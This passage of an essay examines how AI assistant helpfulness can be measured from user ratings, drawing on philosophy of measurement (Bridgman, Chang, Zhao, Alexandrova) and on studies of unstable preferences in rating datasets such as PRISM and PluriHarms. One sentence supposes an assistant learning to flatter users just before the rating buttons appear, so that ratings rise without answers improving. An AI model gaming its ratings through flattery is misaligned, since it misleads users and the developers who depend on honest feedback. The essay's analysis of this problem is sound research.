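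Hempel's other objection concerns dispositions, such as being soluble in water. An operationalist might define "soluble" as "dissolves if someone puts it in water". If the definition covers only things people have tested, a lump of sugar that nobody ever puts in water is neither soluble nor insoluble. If it rules out only things that fail the test, a stone that has never been near water counts as soluble. Helpfulness has the same problem, because users never rate most of the answers they get. The obvious repair is to call an answer helpful if the user *would* give it a thumbs-up when asked. That is a fact about ratings, and may have little to do with whether the answer does Ruth any good. But it holds even if nobody asks, so the operationalist has accepted that something about the answer and the user exists before the measurement.

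### Retreats and repairs

Bridgman didn't hold the strict view for long. In 1938 he conceded that his statement equating concepts with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he said he felt he had "created a Frankenstein". He explained that he had only wanted people to analyse science in terms of what scientists do.

Bridgman's 1927 book was less strict than its slogans suggest. He wrote that physics is full of constructs that nobody experiences directly, and that some of them can be reached through several independent operations. He suggested that this is what people mean when they call such things real. By this test, the stress inside a solid body was real, but an electric field wasn't, because physicists only detected it through the force and charge that defined it. Helpfulness would pass if researchers could detect it in some way other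 than through ratings, which is much the same evidence a realist asks for.

Chang defends a moderate operationalism in which measurement supplies only part of a concept's meaning. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood had kilns hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass, so he made a new temperature scale based on how much pieces of clay shrank. The clay scale began above the point where mercury thermometers stopped, and under Bridgman's strict rule it defined a separate concept. But people wanted the readings in Fahrenheit. Wedgwood linked the two scales through the expansion of silver and got 21,877°F for his air furnace.

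The chemist John Frederic Daniell found some of the converted figures impossible. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, with little more fuel, so its melting point couldn't be four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Daniell didn't need a better thermometer to argue this, because he relied on what people knew from heating things. Chang argues that such knowledge is part of the meaning of "temperature", even though heating a crucible doesn't measure anything.

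People also respond to an assistant's answers in ways other than rating them, such as sending a draft unchanged, rewriting half of it, or giving up and phoning a friend. If ratings put legal letters well above recipes, but users rewrote nearly every letter and followed the recipes exactly, a developer would have reason to distrust the ratings even before finding a replacement for them. What users do is fallible evidence too, since Ruth sent the firm draft and later regretted it, but it lets a moderate operationalist say that a rating procedure has gone wrong.

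The philosopher Elina Vessonen defends a different moderate view, that researchers can and sometimes should define a concept by a test. Her reason is caution. An early intelligence researcher, for example, might have a set of memory tasks, vocabulary questions and puzzles but not know what makes people good at them. By defining "intelligence" as performance on these tasks for now, the researcher avoids guessing what causes the scores, without denying that something does. This caution seems wise, because the psychometrician Andrew Maul found that questionnaires about psychological properties that don't exist can pass the usual validity checks.

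Vessonen also answers the charge that operationalists can define a concept however they like. She draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a scientific concept to resemble the ordinary one, to be exact and simple, and above all to help scientists find generalisations. A test of helpfulness that didn't measure whether answers were true would do badly on resemblance. Researchers can also sometimes translate between the many concepts that different tests produce. For example, two common depression scales give different weight to bodily symptoms, but researchers have worked out which score on one corresponds to the score that counts as remission on the other. They didn't need to settle whether both scales measure the same thing.

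She recommends that researchers name the test whenever they make a claim based on it. A developer would write that a new model is "more helpful, as judged by paid raters under our current instructions". That would be an improvement on most product announcements, but it works only if readers remember the qualification. The developer uses the word "helpful" for its ordinary meaning, and customers will understand it that way. Boring had the same problem with "intelligence" and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical term.

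An operational definition also doesn't show that the numbers represent amounts. A developer can define helpfulness as the result of a test, but the definition doesn't make the steps between the mediator's grades equal. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that psychologists adopted a special definition of measurement that draws attention away from whether numbers represent amounts. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and the mediator's grades meet that definition however uneven the steps between them are.

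### Useful first, real later

In 2023, the philosopher Kino Zhao proposed a way to trust a test without assuming that its target exists or defining the target as the test result. Zhao's main example is a company that surveys its customers to decide whether to change its service. The company hopes the changes will increase satisfaction, then loyalty and eventually profit. If profit rises as the survey's designers promised, the survey has worked. It is much harder to show that it worked by detecting how satisfied each customer really was, and Zhao sees no reason the company must show this before calling the survey valid.

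Most theories of measurement assume instead that an attribute exists and that measurement describes it. They count a test as valid if the description is accurate, so a valid test implies a real attribute. This is why psychologists have argued from successful tests that intelligence or personality traits are real. Zhao replies that a measure can succeed for other reasons. German foresters developed standard methods for calculating how much timber a forest would yield, and then planted and cut forests to make them easier to count. The methods came to fit the forests well partly because the foresters had changed the forests. Organisations also reuse old surveys out of habit and check new ones against them, so a choice once made to save money can become the standard.

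Measuring sometimes changes the concept being measured. In the nineteenth century, campaigners argued that wives should own a share of household property because housework was labour. People couldn't settle whether housework counts as labour the way they settle which of two rods is longer. But the answer wasn't arbitrary, and in Zhao's view it changed what people understand labour to be.

Zhao takes another case from the education researcher Lorrie Shepard. Suppose students who want to become doctors learn that science courses raise their scores on the MCAT, the American medical school admission test, and take them instead of humanities courses. The test then gets worse at identifying who will do well in medical school. If validity is a relation between scores and a real aptitude, it seems odd that students could change it by choosing different courses, and even odder to say the test was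 never valid, since it used to work. But if validity means fitness for a use, the test was valid until the change in students' courses made it less useful for predicting who would do well.

A realist can explain this case too. On Borsboom's causal definition of validity, students can weaken the link between aptitude and scores by preparing for the test, just as rust can weaken the spring in a set of scales. So the case shows that validity can change, but it doesn't show that researchers can do without aptitude. Ratings can lose validity in the same way. Training pushes an assistant towards whatever raters reward, so ratings that picked out good answers before training may do so less well afterwards.

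Zhao proposes that researchers address validity first and existence last. They begin by asking whether a test does what its users need in a particular setting. If several tests do, researchers can look for a theory that explains why. One possible theory is that the tests all measure the same attribute. Researchers should conclude that the attribute exists only if that theory explains a great deal, because stronger claims about the world need more evidence.

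This differs from operationalism because Zhao doesn't say what "satisfaction" means. The survey can fail, since profit might not rise, whereas a strict operationalist's survey measures survey satisfaction by definition. Two surveys might also turn out to measure the same thing. Until there is a theory, Zhao leaves open whether a valid test is even a measurement.

### When people disagree about the use

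Zhao expects little ambiguity about whether a test is valid, because people almost always develop tests with a specific use in mind. That is plausible for the company, which wants profit and can measure it. But an assistant's ratings have several uses. The developer may want users to come back, Ruth wants both her money and her relationship with her brother, and the mediator wants people to stay on speaking terms. Thumbs-ups could be valid for the developer's purpose but useless for the mediator's. This is consistent with Zhao's account, which ties validity to a use, but the account doesn't settle which use should guide the assistant's training.

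Suppose they all agree that the use is to help users. To find out whether thumbs-ups are useful for that, the developer needs some way to tell which users the assistant has helped, which was the original problem. Zhao says that an entrance exam serves its purpose if the students who do well on it go on to do well academically. But that judgement relies on their later grades, and someone could ask what those grades measure. People are usually willing to stop asking such questions when the measure is profit, but in Ruth's case they could reasonably go on asking for a long time.

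Zhao could answer that these people disagree about goals, and that talk of "true helpfulness" would only hide the disagreement. This seems right for much of Ruth's case, because no fact about the draft settles how much of the debt a brother's phone calls are worth. But if the draft had also given her the wrong deadline for going to court, Ruth, the developer and the mediator would all have to accept that the deadline was wrong, whatever they wanted from the assistant and however many users came back. For the rest of the case, somebody has to decide whose purposes "helpful" covers before anyone can say whether a rating is useful for measuring helpfulness.

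## Can a target be made by human choices and still be measured wrongly?

On the constructivist view, people partly make a target such as helpfulness when they decide what the word covers. "Construction" can also mean that a person forms a preference only when asked about it. Either kind can happen without the other. A developer could decide tomorrow that "helpful" includes effects on a user's family without changing how Ruth feels about the firm draft. And Ruth might make up her mind about the draft only when the rating buttons appear, even if every developer used the same definition.

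Whether people form preferences on the spot is a question for experiments. The history of the thermometer is a clearer example of how people can create a target by defining it and still measure it wrongly.

### Which fluid expands evenly?

Suppose an instrument maker fills one thermometer with mercury and another with oil. The maker marks each tube 0 at the fluid's level in melting ice and 100 at its level in boiling water, then divides the space between into 100 equal steps. In the same warm bath, the mercury thermometer reads 50 and the oil thermometer reads 49. To find out which is right, the maker needs a thermometer that is already accurate. Van Fraassen raised this difficulty about the first thermometer.

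Philosophers call this circle the problem of coordination, and it arises for other quantities too. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, gives the example of mass. Physicists test a theory of mass by measuring masses, but they need some theory of how mass relates to force and motion to know whether their measurements are reliable.

Mach thought scientists avoid this circularity by choosing a standard fluid. Once they choose mercury, it expands evenly by definition and the oil reads slightly low, so no experiment could show that the choice was mistaken. Hans Reichenbach later said something similar about length. People assume that a measuring rod keeps its length when they carry it across a room. If a force distorted every object equally, nobody could detect it, so Reichenbach treated the assumption as a rule for using the word "length" and not as a discovery.

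This view, conventionalism, makes the choice of a standard look freer than it was. Tal points out that scientists settled on the expansion of air as their standard in the mid-nineteenth century after detailed experiments on which fluids gave reproducible results. If thermometers containing the same fluid often disagree in the same bath, that fluid makes a poor standard, and scientists can tell this without knowing the bath's true temperature.

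Chang describes the whole history as "epistemic iteration", a series of stages in which people start from what they already have and then correct it. Thermoscopes, for example, came between touch and the thermometer. They show that one thing is hotter than another but have no numbers. Steadier instruments let physicists test theories of heat more precisely, and physicists then used the improved theories to make their instruments steadier still.

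Water with little dissolved gas can get hotter than its usual boiling point without bubbling. As Isaac recounts from Chang's history, early investigators therefore had to decide what counted as boiling, where to hold the thermometer, and what the vessel should be made of. They favoured the conditions in which their readings varied least. Because of the circle, Chang concludes that this kind of progress can't mean getting closer to the truth. But investigators could still make mistakes by the standards they had helped to create, and they found and corrected many.

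### Uncertainty that better instruments can't remove

The second, the unit of time, is a target that people made and still measure slightly wrong. International committees defined it as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium atom at absolute zero, and they could have chosen another definition. No laboratory can probe an atom at absolute zero, so every caesium clock departs a little from the definition. Physicists use a model of the clock to estimate the difference and correct for it.

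Tal and Luca Mari, who studies the science of measurement, put corrections like this at the centre of their model-based accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains these accounts by distinguishing indications from outcomes. An indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with an estimate of its uncertainty. People infer the outcome from the indication by modelling the measurement process. For example, they correct a length for the expansion of the measuring rod on a warm day. With a different model, they could infer a different outcome from the same indication. A good model fits what people already know about the quantity and yields consistent outcomes across instruments and settings.

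On this account, Ruth's thumbs-up is an indication. "The firm draft helped Ruth" is an outcome, which a developer can infer only by assuming things about her, such as that she read the whole draft and wasn't just relieved to have something to send. If the developer learned that angry users approve of almost any firm message, they would need to correct for that, just as a length measurement is corrected for the temperature of a warm rod.

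Some uncertainty in a measurement result comes from a vague definition of the thing to measure. Mari and others call this definitional uncertainty. If a builder asks for the length of a steel beam to a hundredth of a millimetre but doesn't give a temperature, a range of lengths fits the request, and a better ruler won't narrow that range.

The definition of helpfulness probably leaves a great deal undecided. Suppose that helpfulness runs from 0 to 100, and that the firm draft deserves 80 if only the first week counts and 30 if a whole year does. Suppose also that raters who have the same period in mind scatter around the right score with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging 100 of them gives a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 points, and averaging 10,000 gives 0.2. But if nobody has decided which period counts, averaging more ratings does not reduce the 50-point gap between 80 and 30, even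 though the developer could report the average to one decimal place.

### Definitions that contain a value judgement

The builder can solve the problem by specifying a temperature, and hardly anyone will care which one. But when a developer specifies the period over which helpfulness is measured, the choice affects how much Ruth's relief this week counts against her brother's silence later.

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, examines sciences that constantly face this difficulty. She calls an empirical claim about causes or correlations "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim, because researchers have to decide what counts as a life going well before they can look for the association. Psychologists mostly use one of three conceptions of well-being: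 a favourable balance of good feelings over bad ones, a person's own judgement that life is going well, or good functioning, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. Their choice limits what they can find. A life-satisfaction questionnaire can't detect that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and a measure of mood can't detect that a tortured artist is doing well and wouldn't want any other life.

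"The new assistant is more helpful" is also a mixed claim if helping people has anything to do with their good. Ruth wants a message that gets her money back, and a developer could call an answer helpful simply because it gives her what she asked for. Alternatively, a helpful answer might have to serve her interests, which may include keeping her relationship with her brother. The developer would then need a view of her interests, and the three conceptions of well-being can give three different ones. The developer also has to decide whether the brother's interests count and what to compare the draft with, since it may be better than no advice but worse than an hour with a sensible friend. Some developers settle some of these questions in published specifications of how their models should behave, but collecting more ratings can't settle them.

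The philosopher Ernest Nagel's work suggests that researchers could keep value judgements out by turning each mixed claim into a conditional, such as "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes reduce it." Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which conditionals are worth studying, and that value judgements keep coming up in the details of the research. She also thinks researchers learn about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they knew how living in institutions affected orphans. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that researchers can pick a definition for other reasons, for instance because nobody has studied it yet. If philosophers or elected bodies choose the definitions, they can ask researchers what they have learned.

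Peters seems right about research reports. "If 'helpful' means preferred by our raters, the new model is more helpful" is a good finding. But a developer who trains an assistant has to reward some answers over others. The assistant will then behave as if one definition were correct, and Ruth will get the same answers whether or not the report includes the "if".

### Loose concepts and arbitrary weights

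Even a developer who faces these choices openly may find that no single definition captures what people mean. In *A Theory of Measurement*, Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) discuss concepts such as poverty, health and disability, whose cases resemble each other in various ways but don't all share any one feature. They call these Ballung concepts, after the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison with a congested urban area with no clear edge.

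Researchers can measure such a concept by picking one precise feature and dropping the rest, but this loses much of the meaning. A table of several indicators keeps more of the meaning but permits fewer comparisons. If one country does better than another on every indicator of health, its population is healthier. But many European countries have mixed results, and Bradburn and colleagues hold that there is no fact of the matter about which of them has the healthiest population. Researchers who want a complete ranking can combine the indicators into a single number, but this requires weights, which are sometimes arbitrary.

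Suppose the developer scores drafts out of 10 for getting the money back and for keeping the peace. The firm draft gets 8 and 2, and the gentle one gets 4 and 7. If the money has weight w and peace has weight 1 − w, the firm draft's total is 2 + 6w and the gentle draft's is 7 − 3w, so the firm draft scores higher only if w is more than 5/9. A third draft, which gives Ruth the wrong deadline for going to court and insults her brother, gets 3 and 1. It scores lower than both of the others whatever w is, so the developer can say it is the least helpful without deciding how much peace matters relative to the money.

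The weights in a scale can also be plainly bad. Bradburn and colleagues describe a criticism of the Hamilton scale, which adds up the answers to 17 questions to rate the severity of depression from 0 to 52. Suicidality can contribute at most 4 points, insomnia 6 and fidgeting 4. On these items, a patient who has attempted suicide might score the same as one who isn't suicidal but fidgets somewhat and sleeps a little badly. A sedative could improve the score. People decided what counts as "severe depression", and nobody could say exactly where its boundaries are, but a scale that gives those two patients the same score still mismeasures how depressed they are.

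Construct validation, the method Cronbach and Meehl described, ought to catch such problems. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, argue that its logic is much like Chang's account of temperature, because in both, researchers adjust theory and measure to fit each other. They think the method is sound in principle, but that in practice psychologists check correlations and neglect theory.

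Alexandrova and Haybron's example is PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire. Its designers used statistics to cut a long list of English mood words to 20, keeping "attentive" and "alert" but not "joy" or "sadness". Checking how the questionnaire correlates with other things can't repair this, because too many patterns of correlation look plausible. People's evaluations of their lives correlate more closely with material prosperity, while their reported feelings correlate more closely with being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Someone has to decide which pattern a good measure of well-being should show. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore want researchers to check "normative validity" as well, meaning whether a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. A form on which raters score answers for structure, fluency and tone could pass every statistical test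 without measuring whether the answers helped anyone.

### When measuring changes people

Mercury expands in the same way whatever scientists call it, but people often react to how others classify them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the result a looping effect. Someone who receives a diagnosis may read about it, meet others who have it and start to act differently. Doctors may then have to revise their description of the condition.

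The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder documented a similar effect in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. Because students' admission test scores counted towards the ranking, schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high scores, which changed who went to law school. Some schools also moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking didn't count at the time. This mostly changed the scores counted in the ranking rather than who went to law school.

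A constructivist needs to distinguish measurement that changes the target from measurement error. Suppose people use assistants for years and come to expect a firm, fluent message within seconds. They might then rate such messages higher because they want them more. The ratings would be accurate, even though collecting them had helped change what people want. But if an assistant learned to praise users just before the rating buttons appeared, ratings could rise without the answers becoming more helpful.

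### Does anything go?

Constructivism holds that people make the target, but this doesn't let them declare any measure of it correct. People invented the offside rule in football, and referees still get offside wrong. Similarly, if a developer decides that "helpful" covers the six months after a conversation, Ruth's thumbs-up and the mediator's grade can both be mistaken. Everyone at the company could be mistaken about the firm draft at once, which a strict operationalist can't accept.

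Alexandrova adds the condition that once people have made the value choices about measures, methods and standards of evidence, values should no longer affect whether they accept a claim. A developer who chose six months, saw disappointing results and went back to one week would violate this condition.

Research on income and happiness shows how a value-laden target can be mismeasured. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that above about $75,000 a year, more money improved Americans' evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Alexandrova points out, in discussing this result, that whether feelings or evaluations matter more is partly a value judgement. In 2023, however, Kahneman and two colleagues concluded that for most people happiness does keep rising with income. The earlier study's questions were too easy to answer positively, so they couldn't separate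 fairly happy people from very happy ones. Discovering this didn't require changing the definition of emotional well-being.

Definitions can be better or worse too. Carnap required a scientific concept to resemble the ordinary one, which rules out a definition that counts an answer with the wrong court deadline as helpful because Ruth liked it. A definition should also produce reasonably stable results, which is partly why scientists preferred air in thermometers. These requirements rule out many definitions but surely leave more than one acceptable definition of "helpful".

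The remaining definitions are less likely to converge as thermometers did. Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires can gradually stabilise in the same way, because their validity also depends on ethical considerations, which vary with context. Uniform questions aren't always better, since an open-ended question can sometimes draw out what a patient means. Developers face the same problem. If they told raters to judge answers only on grammar, the raters would agree more and the ratings would be more stable, but much less useful.

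### Who gets to choose

If several definitions are acceptable, it matters who picks one. Alexandrova warns against imposition, where researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, and inattention, where researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She wants researchers to state their value judgements and then check whether the finding holds on the rival definitions, as the verdict on the insulting third draft would. If the finding depends on the definition, she thinks they should consult the people concerned.

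Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which ran a national inquiry called "What matters to you?" between 2010 and 2012. The office published its proposed measures of well-being and asked the public whether they gave a complete picture. The final version included happiness and life satisfaction alongside life expectancy and educational achievement. The office settled disputes among experts partly by including as many items as it practically could. That works for a table of national statistics, but training with a single reward score requires weighting the items, and a longer list makes the weights harder to agree on.

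Alexandrova would go further and bring together scholars, the researchers who do the measuring, the officials who use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected. For an AI assistant, that sample would have to include people like Ruth's brother, who may never have used one. Convening such a group would be expensive, as she admits about her own proposal, and a group that deliberates carefully can still choose badly. She claims only that the result has some legitimacy and deserves trust from those whose views were heard. That doesn't show that the definition is correct, but a developer who writes the definition alone can't claim that legitimacy or trust.

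### What nobody chose

A realist can accept nearly all of this and reply that choosing a concept doesn't create the facts it picks out. The committees that chose caesium had no say in how regularly its atoms behave. Isaac supports this reply with the precision of measurements as well as the agreement between methods. Astronomers could settle whether Pluto is a planet by redefining the word, but nobody can bring two numerical readings closer together that way, because the distances between numbers are fixed in advance. If nature weren't stable where scientists probe it, no convention would make their repeated measurements agree. In the late nineteenth century, physicists typically measured the electron's charge to two or three significant figures, and by 2014 they had reached about eleven.

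Likewise, a developer can choose to measure six months of Ruth's life, but what happens in those months depends on Ruth, her brother and luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realism is compatible with a mild conventionalism, in which people choose how to measure something and, if they choose correctly, the word for it refers to a property that exists independently of them.

This reply is convincing for the separate parts of helpfulness, since it is a fact that half the money came back and that the brother stopped calling. It is less convincing for the total. Different thermometers came to agree, but nobody has shown that different methods of weighing money against a brother's phone calls converge on 5/9 or any other number. The developer could let Ruth choose the weight, since it is her money and her brother, but that works only if she has a weight to report.

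## Do people have stable preferences before they are asked?

Ruth may never have thought about how much of the debt a phone call from her brother is worth. If a developer asks her to divide 100 points between getting the money back and keeping the peace, she will probably give an answer, such as 56 and 44. She could be reporting a view she already held or forming one because she was asked. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this difference since the 1960s, mostly by asking people the same question twice in slightly different ways.

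### Bets, epidemics and electric power

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

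Anyone who prefers the safe bet should put a higher price on it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. Carelessness would produce mistakes in both directions, and 144 students (83%) never chose the risky bet and then put a higher price on the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, here $16, and don't adjust far enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

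Both methods therefore gave predictable answers, but the answers did not reflect a single ranking of the bets. A rater could similarly choose the gentle draft over the firm one, then give the firm one a higher mark when grading the two separately.

The wording of a question can affect people's answers as much as the method does. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but only 22% took the certain one. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently under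 the other wording. Some may have taken "200 saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make it a different question, but it's hard to believe that half of them did.

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) draws on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have weakened the link. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random.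 Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

In 1975, the political scientist Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the inconsistent answers to the questions. Perhaps nearly everyone had a stable position, but vague wording made their answers unreliable. This is hard to rule out because a population where most people have no opinion can be as consistent as one where everybody has an opinion but reports it unreliably. Suppose 30% of people have firm opinions and the other 70% toss a coin each time they are asked. Half of the coin-tossers will give the same answer twice, so 65% of all people will. Now suppose everybody leans one way and gives that answer 77% of the time. The probability that they give the same answer twice is 0.77² + 0.23², which is also about 65%.

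A third interview wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because they still predict the same results. Over ten interviews, 30% of people would give the same answer every time under the first account, but fewer than 10% would under the second. Political scientists rarely interview the same voter ten times, but a developer could collect ten ratings from the same rater.

In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed the evidence and argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when a choice is unfamiliar or forces them to trade one good thing for another, and that the method of asking affects the preferences they construct. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had illustrated the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third, who represents the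 view that preferences are constructed, says they are nothing until he calls them.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train AI. They sort responses into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is a view that someone forms from whatever stands out at the time, so it carries some information but may change if the question is reworded. A measurement artefact comes from a misread answer or a misunderstood scale. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may still be taking shape. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to discard or downweight non-attitudes, treat constructed preferences cautiously, fix tasks that produce artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

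They look for these types in two datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

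Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). They then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical.

They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. In the most striking case, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive, scored 87 and 54. Four were artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. Only one was a genuine preference that hadn't settled, from someone who gave 63 and 85 to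 a reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection.

The scores of 10, 50 and 100 might reflect the other answers shown with each greeting, since it is hard to imagine a view about greetings that would justify them. PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers together at the start of a conversation, and two answers from one model at each later turn. A plain greeting might look good beside a garbled reply and dull beside a lively one. This would matter less to a developer who looks only at which answer won in each set. The task took 70 minutes on average, so many repeat ratings were probably minutes apart, and some may have been for answers shown side by side.

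The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and usually counted a case as a non-attitude if the answer was no. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues think this pattern supports their categories, but it partly follows from how they classified the cases. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are because they examined only inconsistent ratings. The 57% is therefore a share of 44 inconsistent cases, and the greeting alone accounts for three of the possible pairs.

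### Similar prompts, different answers

The broader rates have a different problem, which is that they include pairs in which the answers differed. To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs that passed the 0.9 threshold for PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In more than half of the pairs, someone had given different scores to different answers, which raters are supposed to do when one answer is better.

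A robustness check in the same paper gives a much higher rate at the same threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs. Four answers to one opening message make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt and different answers. Such pairs probably make up most of the 43,933. The claim that a typical PRISM rater contradicted themselves on 56% of similar pairs seems to come from this pool, and if so, it is weak evidence about whether preferences are stable.

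PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7, which produced only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words and the other four differed in ways that should affect the rating. The 36% figure includes all seven pairs. On the three equivalent pairs, people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

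Raters were much more consistent on one of the three pairs than on the other two. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2, and 89% of raters gave the two questions scores within 15 points of each other. That figure fell to 63% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software. It was 58% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average rating also fell, from 80 for the first reactor prompt to 65 for the second. Either the wording swayed many people in the same direction, or they saw a real difference that the researcher didn't, since only the first prompt mentions ignoring alarms.

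### Does a wide spread mean an inconsistent rater?

The most quoted finding from Ghafouri and colleagues is that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. They judge consistency by how much a rater's scores vary across prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, they then divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied. They treat a high ratio as a sign that the rater has no stable preference.

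But Li and colleagues varied their prompts on purpose. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected 150 from the whole collection. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. A rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be distinguishing carefully between them, but counts as less consistent than a rater who gives all five a 90, because the second rater's scores have no spread.

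This could also explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, but people who rate everything about self-harm as very harmful would produce the same pattern, because their scores would be high and vary little. To separate unstable ratings from real distinctions between prompts, researchers would have to show people the same prompts again.

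The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. In a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 17 prompts are 11% of the 150. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%, but that would mix the effect of removing inconsistent raters with that of removing consistent ones. The percentage could also refer to a smaller set of prompts.

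In either case, the filter removes half the raters rather than a few unreliable ones. Li and colleagues also aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift can change the majority. Removing a random half of the raters would change some verdicts too, so a developer would need to compare the filter with random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

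Their more modest claim holds despite these problems. Some people do give very different scores to the same answer, and you can't tell from a single rating which people or which answers are affected. The evidence doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Defending a choice nobody made

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal their preferences, because people can justify a choice they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

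Wu takes this as evidence that raters construct preferences during the task. Forgetting could also explain it. The justification page didn't show the two answers together, and the texts were unfamiliar, so people could have chosen for a reason and then forgotten which text they chose. Some justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped answer. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close.

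The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. When the rater explains at length why the firm draft is better, they may be drawing more on the draft on the screen than on the reasons for their original choice. However, the 91% isn't an error rate for preference data, because developers don't normally swap raters' choices.

### Same values, different choices

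Answers can also change while the values behind them stay fixed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) set the values by teaching participants the scoring of a delivery game. Players usually lost one point per move and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while they gained one for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared short stretches of two routes.

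There are at least two sensible ways to do that. One is to count the points the van has collected so far. The other is to ask how far each stretch falls short of the best possible play, which favours a van that heads for the destination over one that picks up a coin while driving away from it. Most reward-learning methods assume that people count points. The researchers tried to push people towards one rule or the other by displaying the relevant numbers, training them to use the rule, or just changing the question. The table shows how many choices each rule predicted correctly.

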